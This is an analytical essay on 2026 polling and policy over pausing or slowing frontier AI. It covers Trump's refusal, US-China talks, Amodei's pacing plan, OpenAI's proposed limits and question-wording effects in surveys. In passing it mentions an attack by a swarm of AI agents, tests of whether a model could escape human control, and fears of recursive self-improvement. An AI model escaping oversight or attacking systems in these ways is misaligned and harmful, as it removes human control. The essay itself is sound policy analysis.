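How much the United States would lose by pausing depends on how far ahead it is. President Trump says that it is ahead "by a lot". If so, it could pause briefly and still be in front at the end. The case against even a short pause is stronger if the race is close, as Stanford HAI's description of leading models as "nearly indistinguishable" suggests. Either way, anyone who thinks that leading matters would find it hard to defend a long pause by one country alone.

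Being first is also worth much less if nobody can control the winning system. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic, raised this objection the week of the poll. He wanted the United States and China to slow down together, and warned that otherwise they would be in an equally dangerous race.

### Trump's answer to the AI companies

Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, the first day of fieldwork. Reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He said "we can put guardrails", but gave no details. He blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

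Trump had dismissed fears of extinction three days earlier, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some respondents may therefore have known his view before the survey began.

By 26 September Trump's language was harsher. The United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", he said, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared the warnings to climate change and the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, both of which he calls hoaxes. He also opposed working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

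Trump was turning down a request from the companies he expects to win the race. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the frontier models the United States competes with. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told their leaders that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. This is a fair challenge, but rival companies may break antitrust law if they agree to hold back, which is why Dario Amodei had asked Washington for an exemption. Each company also worries about its American rivals as Trump worries about China. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that this domestic rivalry has put the most pressure on the companies.

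### Whether a pause could be mutual

The competition argument would be much weaker if China stopped too. Shortly before the poll, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year break. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that Washington might use the talks to contain Chinese technology. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down, but that they still had plenty to discuss.

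Trump and President Xi Jinping then met twice in two months. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after their September summit in Washington, the governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. Trump made his remark about brakes on the same day.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not explain them. China's official account mentioned closer communication and preventing security risks. Bessent said that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action. Thorbecke calls this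 the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation.

None of these steps limits how powerful a system either country may build. An incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a military crisis and might build some trust, but it falls far short of a mutual pause. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety even without trusting China or slowing its own development. If so, safety talks may succeed for years without making a pause more likely.

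China's position is less clear than the competition argument usually implies. A policy framework that Beijing released in September lists loss of control among the risks of AI. Tencent published an 81-page safety document that included independent tests with its latest model, and DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether one of its systems could escape human control. Thorbecke thinks such work is "punching holes" in the claim that America cannot slow down because of China. It does weaken the idea that Chinese companies ignore the danger, but it doesn't show that they would stop, and Chinese officials still publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. However, the clearest public refusal to slow down came from Trump, so nobody has found out what China would do if the United States offered to stop.

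### Public opinion on the benefits

Many Americans like AI, although polls disagree about how many. HarrisX interviewed 2,011 registered voters in July 2026 and found that 56% had a favourable view of it and 36% an unfavourable one. It also found that 72% agreed AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks, and 71% believed AI was the start of a new industrial revolution. The 71% is weaker evidence of enthusiasm, since people can expect a revolution and still dread it. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026), a New York Post article about the poll, does not name a sponsor and paraphrases the questions.

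A Fox News poll of voters in April found almost the reverse, with 43% favourable and 54% unfavourable. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* puts the favourable share of Americans at 49%. Sampling error alone cannot explain the 13-point difference between HarrisX and Fox News. Americans are probably roughly divided, with HarrisX's figure at the high end.

Someone can also view AI favourably and still want a pause, since they may be happy with today's chatbots and see no need for more powerful ones. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that when a separate Fox News poll in May asked voters to weigh protecting the public interest against promoting innovation, most put the public interest first.

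Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in June 2026. Reports describe the survey as the firm's own and name no outside client. Zhang and Johnson add in *AI becomes a top global concern* that the firm has no link with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs. The firm asked whether AI would make society better or worse. The balance of opinion was most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the UK and Germany. All five were in the September poll, and the June survey did not cover Spain, the sixth country. Nigerians were the most optimistic, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Politico's poll therefore put the benefit argument to some of the publics least likely to accept it, and the same question might have produced a very different result in Nigeria or Vietnam.

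### Public opinion on the race

The 15-country survey also asked which country was ahead in AI, a question that press reports paraphrase as being about "capability and innovation". More people named China than the United States in 11 countries, all except the US, Japan, India and Vietnam. Only 23% of Germans thought the United States was ahead. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a "clear majority" for China in all 11, but Flanders-China's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the share in Canada, Britain and France as at least 40%, so "plurality" is probably the safer word.

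A warning that a pause would give China the lead may do little to persuade people who believe China already leads, but they may still dislike the idea of China leading. Respondents trusted models from their own country most, and China attracted both strong trust and strong distrust.

Americans' answers differed widely between polls. In Public First's survey, 51% said the United States was leading in AI and 24% said China, according to Futurism. Pew asked 3,488 US adults a similar question in the same month, and 36% said China while only 12% said the United States. Pew also offered the answer "about equally advanced", which 18% chose, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026). Even if all of that 18% had picked the United States, its share would have reached only 30%. A third of Pew's respondents were not sure. Many Americans evidently have no settled view of who is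 ahead, and few in Pew's sample shared Trump's confidence.

Those results come from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, published in July 2026. Pew also asked how important it was for the US to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. For 43% it was extremely or very important, for 34% somewhat important, and for 22% not too or not at all important. The competition argument therefore appeals to a goal that 77% of Americans consider at least somewhat important. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%). The difference by age was even larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over saying so but only 26% of those under 30.

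### Safety against the lead

When pollsters ask about both safety and competition with China, Americans rate safety higher. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about an October AP-NORC poll, reports that about eight in ten US adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately and could call both important, so opponents of a pause can fairly reply that the ratings are little evidence of what people would choose if safety meant falling behind.

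Napolitan News Service (2026) put that choice directly to 1,000 registered voters, asking whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. The table compares their answers with responses to two Public First questions that also mentioned falling behind or another country's lead.

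| Poll | Respondents | Put safety or regulation first | Put keeping up first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 2024 | UK adults | 43% | 39% | 18% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | US registered voters | 43% | 33% | 23% |
| Public First, September 2026 | French adults | 42.6% | 40.2% | 17.2% |

The cautious answer led each time, but only the American lead, at 10 points, is clearly outside its margin of error of about 5.4 points. The French result is the most useful for testing the competition argument, because the same people also answered the question about a pause. The cautious side led by 14.9 points on the pause question and by 2.4 points on the question that mentioned falling behind. The two questions differ in other ways, so competition may not explain the whole drop, but the drop is large enough to suggest that some people find the argument persuasive.

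The prospect of falling behind seems to have had less effect in the UK and Canada, perhaps because few respondents there thought of their own country as a contender. About 53% in those countries accepted falling behind, a higher share than supported a pause in any country.

The reply that pollsters hid the risk of falling behind is therefore only partly right. The Politico question about a pause did not mention that risk, but other questions did, including one in the same survey. Those questions mentioned losing the lead but not what might follow, such as the cyberattacks that worry Bessent. As far as the reports show, they also did not describe what losing control of an AI system would involve, so it is hard to know which side fuller questions would have helped.

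## The case for slowing and regulating instead

Many people who worry about advanced AI want companies to keep building more powerful systems, but more slowly or under binding safety rules. The Public First question apparently did not include this view among its answers.

### Why slow down without stopping

Development becomes more dangerous when AI systems gain abilities faster than researchers learn to control them. A slowdown gives them time to catch up and still lets new medical treatments and other benefits arrive sooner than they would after a pause. This compromise works well if a modest delay removes most of the danger, but if researchers need decades, it only postpones the disaster that advocates of a pause fear.

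Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make their systems safer. He did not think a pause made sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. He compares studying the dangers in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

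That explains why he rejected a pause in 2023, but not why he now prefers a slowdown, since researchers could also study current models during a pause. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives other reasons for calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might otherwise build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

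Supporters of this view often ask for slower development and regulation together, but either can exist without the other. A law requiring safety tests would hardly delay a company whose models pass easily, and companies could slow down without any law. In June 2026 Amodei asked mainly for regulation. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), he proposed that outside testers examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and that governments be able to block or reverse its release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. In September Amodei added a limit on the speed of development.

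### Amodei's three steps

Two developments changed his mind. He writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He also took the Hugging Face attack as a warning. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

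His first step is for each leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. He suggests groups such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for its competitors, and asked governments to require it of other companies.

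The slowing would come in the second step, in which companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". They would need government support because some forms of coordination may be illegal. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on this order and expects some steps to be much harder than others.

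Anthropic promised to let outsiders check its work, but it did not promise to slow down alone, and it made a slower pace depend largely on others joining in. Amodei's outline of the three steps gives no figure for how fast is too fast.

The plan differs from a pause because companies would keep training new models. In his words, "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A company would take as long as it needed to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that it had done so. On the day the essay appeared, Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, went further and called for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models. A regulator with that power could stop one model while the rest of the industry carried on. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Heck also wanted the government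 to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China.

### Replies from Altman, Musk and others

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right." Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so he has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more reserved. He thought the direction was right but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026).

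These replies commit the companies to less than the headlines suggested. Altman accepted the first step, which makes a company easier to check but does not by itself slow it down. Musk committed to nothing in his three-word reply. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, which is some evidence that companies will hold back on their own. But a company can delay one model for a few weeks without falling behind its competitors, so this is weak evidence of how it would behave under a lasting limit.

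Sacchi and Buzzelli report that Chinese officials immediately objected to the third step, describing the proposal as an American-led attempt to contain their country's AI development.

### Objections to letting the industry set the pace

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not think an industry can restrain itself when its leaders profit from going faster.

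Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also disputes the comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the firms they oversee. He argues that supervisors influence banks only because the government can punish them severely. An evaluator who works at a company's invitation can report a problem but cannot fine anyone. This is a good objection to the first step alone, but it is weaker against the whole programme because Anthropic also asked for laws and for a government power to block models.

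The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. A limit on everyone's speed could protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect. That risk is a reason for someone other than the leading company to set the limit, but it does not show that development is safe at its current speed.

Critics and supporters also disagree about antitrust law. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that legal uncertainty discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause. It quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a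 ruse and want safety talks structured without one. If the law does prevent companies from agreeing to pause, refusing them any protection could keep them racing. A narrow exemption for talks under government supervision would largely address both concerns.

Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while it tries to improve the industry's safety practices, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. The disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes careful engineering and a moderate delay can make the risks very small, and anyone who doubts that has little reason to prefer a slowdown to a pause.

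### The November proposals

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would combine risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps across the industry, despite President Trump's public opposition to a slowdown.

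On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A laboratory could pass a limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

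OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure because it is a single number that outsiders could check. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely words. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also expected it to push them towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss such gains.

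The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on the same day for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out his plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so for now his plan contains less binding regulation than Amodei's.

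| Proposal | How it differs from a pause | Who would apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | Training continues, at a speed that leaves time for safety work | Companies first, then governments |
| OpenAI's limits | Development continues until a laboratory reaches a limit without adequate safeguards | AI laboratories, by agreement |
| Burnham's compact | Countries agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Governments |

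OpenAI's plan comes closest to a pause. Laboratories could continue for now, but any that reached a limit without adequate safeguards would have to stop there.

### Polls that measure this view

Several polls found large majorities for slower or more closely regulated development, most of them in the United States.

| Poll | When | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11-country study | Spring 2024 | 24,493 people | Majority in every country for an independent AI regulator |
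| Fox News | December 2025 | US registered voters | About 80% for careful development, 20% for rapid |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | 66% for mandatory standards, 21% for a ban on more powerful AI |
| CBS News | September 2026 | Americans | Slow development down but do not stop it |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
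| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | 86% for independent safety standards, 9% against |

AP-NORC, a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, used a probability-based panel. Its poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points and found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The pace was "about right" for 27% of respondents (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The events of September seem to have barely changed this opinion, since 63% had already said in February that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). A September survey of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a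 new group founded by the former congressional candidate Alex Bores, found a lower figure of about half (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

People who think AI is developing too fast may want either a slower pace or a pause, so these figures do not show which they prefer. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked a tougher question than most, whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The result has the same weakness, because people who want a pause would mostly say yes to that too. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which suggests that many of these respondents would not be satisfied with voluntary promises.

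Many people support both remedies when pollsters ask about each separately. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. So at least a third must have supported both.

Questions that make people choose between remedies are more useful here. In a CBS News poll published on 18 September, three days after Public First's fieldwork ended, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet still preferred slowing development to stopping it. This is good evidence that many people take the danger seriously without wanting a halt.

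The most direct comparison comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, which both studies and campaigns on AI policy. The institute asked voters to choose between pairs of policies, including standards and a ban. The standards would require companies to prevent their most advanced models from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. The ban, in effect a conditional pause, would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, with 13% unsure. They also preferred mandatory safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

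The 45-point lead is too large to be easily explained by the sample of online volunteers, with its 4.2-point margin of error, or by the mention of bioweapons, which probably made standards more attractive. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News comparison between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries such as China. That comparison is less useful because supporters of a pause and of light regulation could both have chosen the careful approach.

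Evidence from outside the United States is older. The 11-country study covered four of Public First's six countries (the US, the UK, Germany and France) but not Spain or Canada. Support for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, which produces text or images, ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK. Sacchi and Buzzelli date the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–2025 in another, but both dates are well before the warnings of September 2026. People favoured the strictest rules on workplace AI when it cut jobs without increasing profits, and much looser rules when it created new jobs too. Some support for regulation therefore has little to do with fear of losing control of AI, and slowing AI development would not necessarily address the concerns behind it.

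### How people who wanted a slowdown might have answered Public First

The CBS finding implies that many Americans had to pick their second choice in the Public First poll. Quinnipiac asked a similar question with four options, and its figures allow a rough estimate of what those people chose. The estimate is inferred from two separate polls, and neither pollster measured it.

The Quinnipiac University Poll reports that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The other 23% chose one of the two remaining options, presumably keeping the present pace and speeding up, or gave no opinion. Public First found that 48% supported a pause, 31% supported continuing and 21% were undecided.

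If both polls represent the same public, at least 18 of the 48 percentage points for a pause, or about three in eight, came from people who would not have chosen to stop if given four options. At least 8 of the 31 points for continuing must also have come from people who wanted companies to slow down or stop, because only 23% wanted neither.

A fuller estimate requires assuming that everyone who wanted to stop chose a pause, everyone who wanted the present pace or a faster one chose to continue, and everyone without an opinion was undecided. If 5% had no opinion, then 18% wanted the present pace or a faster one, and the other 13 points for continuing came from people who wanted a slowdown. Those 13 points are 28% of the 47 points for a slowdown. Between 2% and 13% gave no opinion on Quinnipiac's other questions, so the table covers that range.

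| Assumed share with no opinion | Slowdown supporters choosing a pause | Choosing to continue | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38% | 21% | 40% |
| 5% | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| 13% | 38% | 45% | 17% |

In every row, nearly two-fifths of people who wanted a slowdown would have chosen a pause. If a tenth of those who wanted to stop did not choose a pause, perhaps because they disagreed that AI was already "good enough", the figure rises to 45%. How the rest split between continuing and undecided is much less certain. People who mainly fear losing control probably chose a pause, while those who want safety tests but expect great medical benefits probably chose to continue. Others may have disliked both statements and picked neither.

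The AI Policy Institute's results support the general pattern. When voters had to choose between the ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban, up from 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. If the same 21% chose the ban both times, the other 42 points came from people who had preferred standards or been unsure, and between 44% and 64% of those who preferred standards must have switched to the ban. This is higher than the estimate for Public First, as one would expect, because having no regulation is a less appealing alternative than continuing for the sake of AI's benefits. The share of unsure voters also rose from 13% to 20% when standards were not an option, close to the 21% of Americans undecided in Public First's poll.

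No similar estimate is possible for the other five countries, but the middle view appears to be common in Britain too. In the 11-country study, more than 80% of British respondents wanted an AI regulator, while at most 50.8% of those in the September 2026 poll chose a pause. Unless support for a regulator has fallen since, at least 29% of British adults want one but did not choose a pause.

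## How the wording of the question affects the answer

Public First found that 48% of Americans favoured a pause, but three other polls since the summer of 2025 put support at about two-thirds. The other pollsters asked whether people supported a pause, while Public First asked respondents to choose between a pause and a second statement that had its own appeal. This difference probably explains most of the gap.

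### The questions side by side

In the summer of 2025, the survey company Verasight asked 1,509 US adults about a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour, 16% were against and 17% were not sure. Two months later, Bryson Gillette conducted a survey for the Future of Life Institute, whose *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports 64% support for an immediate pause. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found 68% support for Sanders and Casar's bill, with 25% opposed, according to Common Dreams.

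The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled Americans earlier, in April 2023, a few weeks after the institute's open letter. In the table, words in quotation marks are exact and the rest is paraphrase.

| Poll | Date and US sample | Sponsor | Proposal or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023, 2,444 adults | Rethink Priorities | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research, which "some" technology leaders wanted and others did not | 51% for, 25% against, 20% neutral, 4% don't know |
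| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025, 1,509 adults | Verasight | "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause" on systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% for, 16% against, 17% not sure |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | Future of Life Institute | "Immediate pause until safety is proven" (a label, not the full question) | 64% for |
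| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | AI Policy Institute | Ban on more powerful AI "for the time being", or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress | Published 9 September 2026, more than 1,300 likely voters | None named | Temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
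| Public First | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Politico | Pause because AI is "good enough" and to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 21% undecided |
| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 adults | CBS News | Stop AI development, slow it down, keep the current pace or speed it up | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% current pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Quinnipiac University | Stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |

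Sampling error cannot explain the 19-point gap between the Verasight and Public First polls. Their published margins of error are 3.1 and 2.2 points, so the margin of error for the difference is √(3.1² + 2.2²), or 3.8 points.

A change in opinion is not a convincing explanation either. Data for Progress published its result four days before Public First began interviewing, so support would have had to fall by 20 points in about a week. The Data for Progress figure is also almost the same as Verasight's from a year earlier.

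Support for a pause was 19 points lower in Public First's poll than in Verasight's. Opposition was 15 points higher and the undecided share only 4 points higher, so the main thing to explain is why more people opposed a pause when Public First asked.

### Naming an alternative

A respondent who hears a single proposal compares it with whatever comes to mind, if anything. If the pollster names an alternative, some people find they prefer it. Stanley Payne's guide to questionnaires, *The Art of Asking Questions* (1951), gives an example. When interviewers asked whether most manufacturers could avoid laying off workers in slack periods, 63% of respondents said yes and 22% said no. When the question also offered the view that layoffs were unavoidable, 35% thought companies could avoid them and 41% chose the alternative.

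The effect can be just as large for AI. The AI Policy Institute's results for a temporary ban swung by 42 points depending on whether the alternative was no regulation or mandatory standards, though *AI Toplines* (2026), which contains the full questionnaire, describes the ban in almost identical words in both cases. The institute also found that a local ban on data centres had 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no special AI rules, but 38% when the alternative was data centres with safeguards.

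Navigator Research tested two replies to an argument for building more data centres. A reply that called for building them with protections for consumers and the environment had a net score of +44, while one that called for slowing or stopping construction had a net score of +4. Each 1% of respondents who switch sides changes a net score by two points, so the 40-point difference is equivalent to about a fifth of respondents switching.

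Offering a choice does not always reduce support, however, because the result depends on how attractive the alternative is. The AI Policy Institute gave voters arguments for and against a formal safety review for advanced models, then asked whether they supported one, and 65% did. When it asked them to choose between a review and light-touch oversight, 68% chose the review.

Public First's alternative to a pause was fairly attractive because it mentioned significant benefits. Someone who would accept a pause if asked about it alone might still prefer new medical treatments. This is the best single explanation for the gap, since it accounts for the larger number of people against a pause.

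### The tendency to agree

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of objections. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested for it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) by giving random groups of Americans opposite statements. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 57% of the other agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. If the two groups were alike, at least 17% would have agreed with both statements.

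A 2023 survey described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) may show the same tendency in opinions about AI. In that survey, 48.9% of respondents said that AI development was too fast, but 71.0% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow it down. At least 22% therefore agreed to slow down something they had not called too fast. Much of this gap may not reflect bias, because 18.6% were not sure about the pace and might sensibly have favoured caution. If all of them agreed, the gap could be explained by as few as 3.5% of respondents supporting a slowdown despite thinking the pace was fine or too slow.

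Agreement bias may also have raised the AI Policy Institute's highest figure for anything like a pause. In its June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The statement mentioned no drawback or alternative, and the only answers were "agree", "disagree" and "not sure".

Researchers can reduce the bias by asking about both sides. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with a statement supporting regulation to slow AI and with another opposing it. The researchers reversed the scores on the second statement, so that a 6 became a 2. Someone who gave both statements a 6 would therefore average 4, the midpoint. The survey also included a third statement, in favour of public campaigns to slow AI. Someone who gave all three a 6 would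 average about 4.7, so the method did not remove the bias completely.

The bias towards agreeing should raise measured support in polls about a single proposal. Verasight's respondents could favour or oppose the idea on a five-point scale, which probably made the effect smaller than if they could only agree or disagree. Public First's respondents chose between two statements, so a wish to be agreeable gave them no reason to prefer a pause.

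### A condition for ending the pause

In all three polls with about two-thirds support, the pause would last until a condition was met: stronger regulations, proof of safety, or a new federal department with rules to enforce. Public First apparently set no such condition. A condition should raise support because it suggests people will still get AI's benefits later. It also makes opposing the pause less comfortable, since someone who rejects a pause "until safety is proven" may seem to accept unsafe AI.

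The CBS and Quinnipiac questions, which Hendrix reproduces, allow a rough test of the effect of wording. Both pollsters interviewed people within about a week of each other and offered four choices about the speed of AI development, but only Quinnipiac said that companies would stop or slow down until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% chose stopping and 14% chose the current pace, compared with 12% and 37% in the CBS poll. These gaps are far larger than the margin of error of about 4 points. However, the safety condition may not explain all of the difference, because Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and CBS about AI research and development in general.

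Public First found in 2024 that conditions could change opinions about AI. British adults were fairly evenly divided over AI diagnosis of patients when the firm first asked, according to Dupont and colleagues. Support rose to 73% if a human doctor double-checked the result, and to 65% if people could choose whether to use AI diagnosis. More than two-thirds opposed a system that patients would have to use.

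These people were responding to more than clever wording. A diagnosis that a doctor checks is safer than one that nobody checks, so it is reasonable to support only the safer version. Likewise, a pause that ends when new rules are ready is a different policy from a pause with no stated end, so someone could consistently support the pause in Verasight's question and choose to continue in Public First's.

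The choice of condition seems to matter less than whether the question includes one. Governments could pass stronger regulations within a year or two, but nobody knows how to prove that very powerful AI is safe. Yet support in the Verasight and Bryson Gillette polls differed by only 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Respondents may not have thought much about how long each condition would take to meet, or other differences between the surveys may have cancelled out the effect.

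### Mentioning experts

Verasight began its question by saying that some experts had proposed a pause. People who have not thought about AI policy may take this as a good reason to support one, so the phrase probably raised support.

Rethink Priorities tried to weaken this kind of cue in 2023. One version of an earlier question by the pollster YouGov said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had signed it, and added that others disagreed. It found 51% support for a pause, compared with 58% to 61% across YouGov's three versions, and suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the difference.

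That is plausible, but Rethink Priorities also used a different online panel and offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose. Support varied by only 3 points across YouGov's three versions, even though one included a short statement of opposition. The mention of experts therefore probably added a few points to Verasight's figure rather than 10 or 20.

### What would stop

Verasight asked about AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, which sounds more threatening than the "more powerful" AI in reports of Public First's question. Under Verasight's wording, companies could also keep improving their chatbots during a pause. Both differences should make people more likely to support one.

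The survey for the Future of Life Institute gives some idea of the size of this effect. Bryson Gillette described two levels of AI to the same respondents. "Expert-level AI" would perform as well as skilled humans across many tasks, and "Superhuman AI" would far exceed the best human performance at almost all mental tasks. Of the respondents, 56% thought companies should never develop expert-level AI, or should do so only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. The figure was 64% for superhuman AI, so the more alarming description raised support for restrictions by 8 points.

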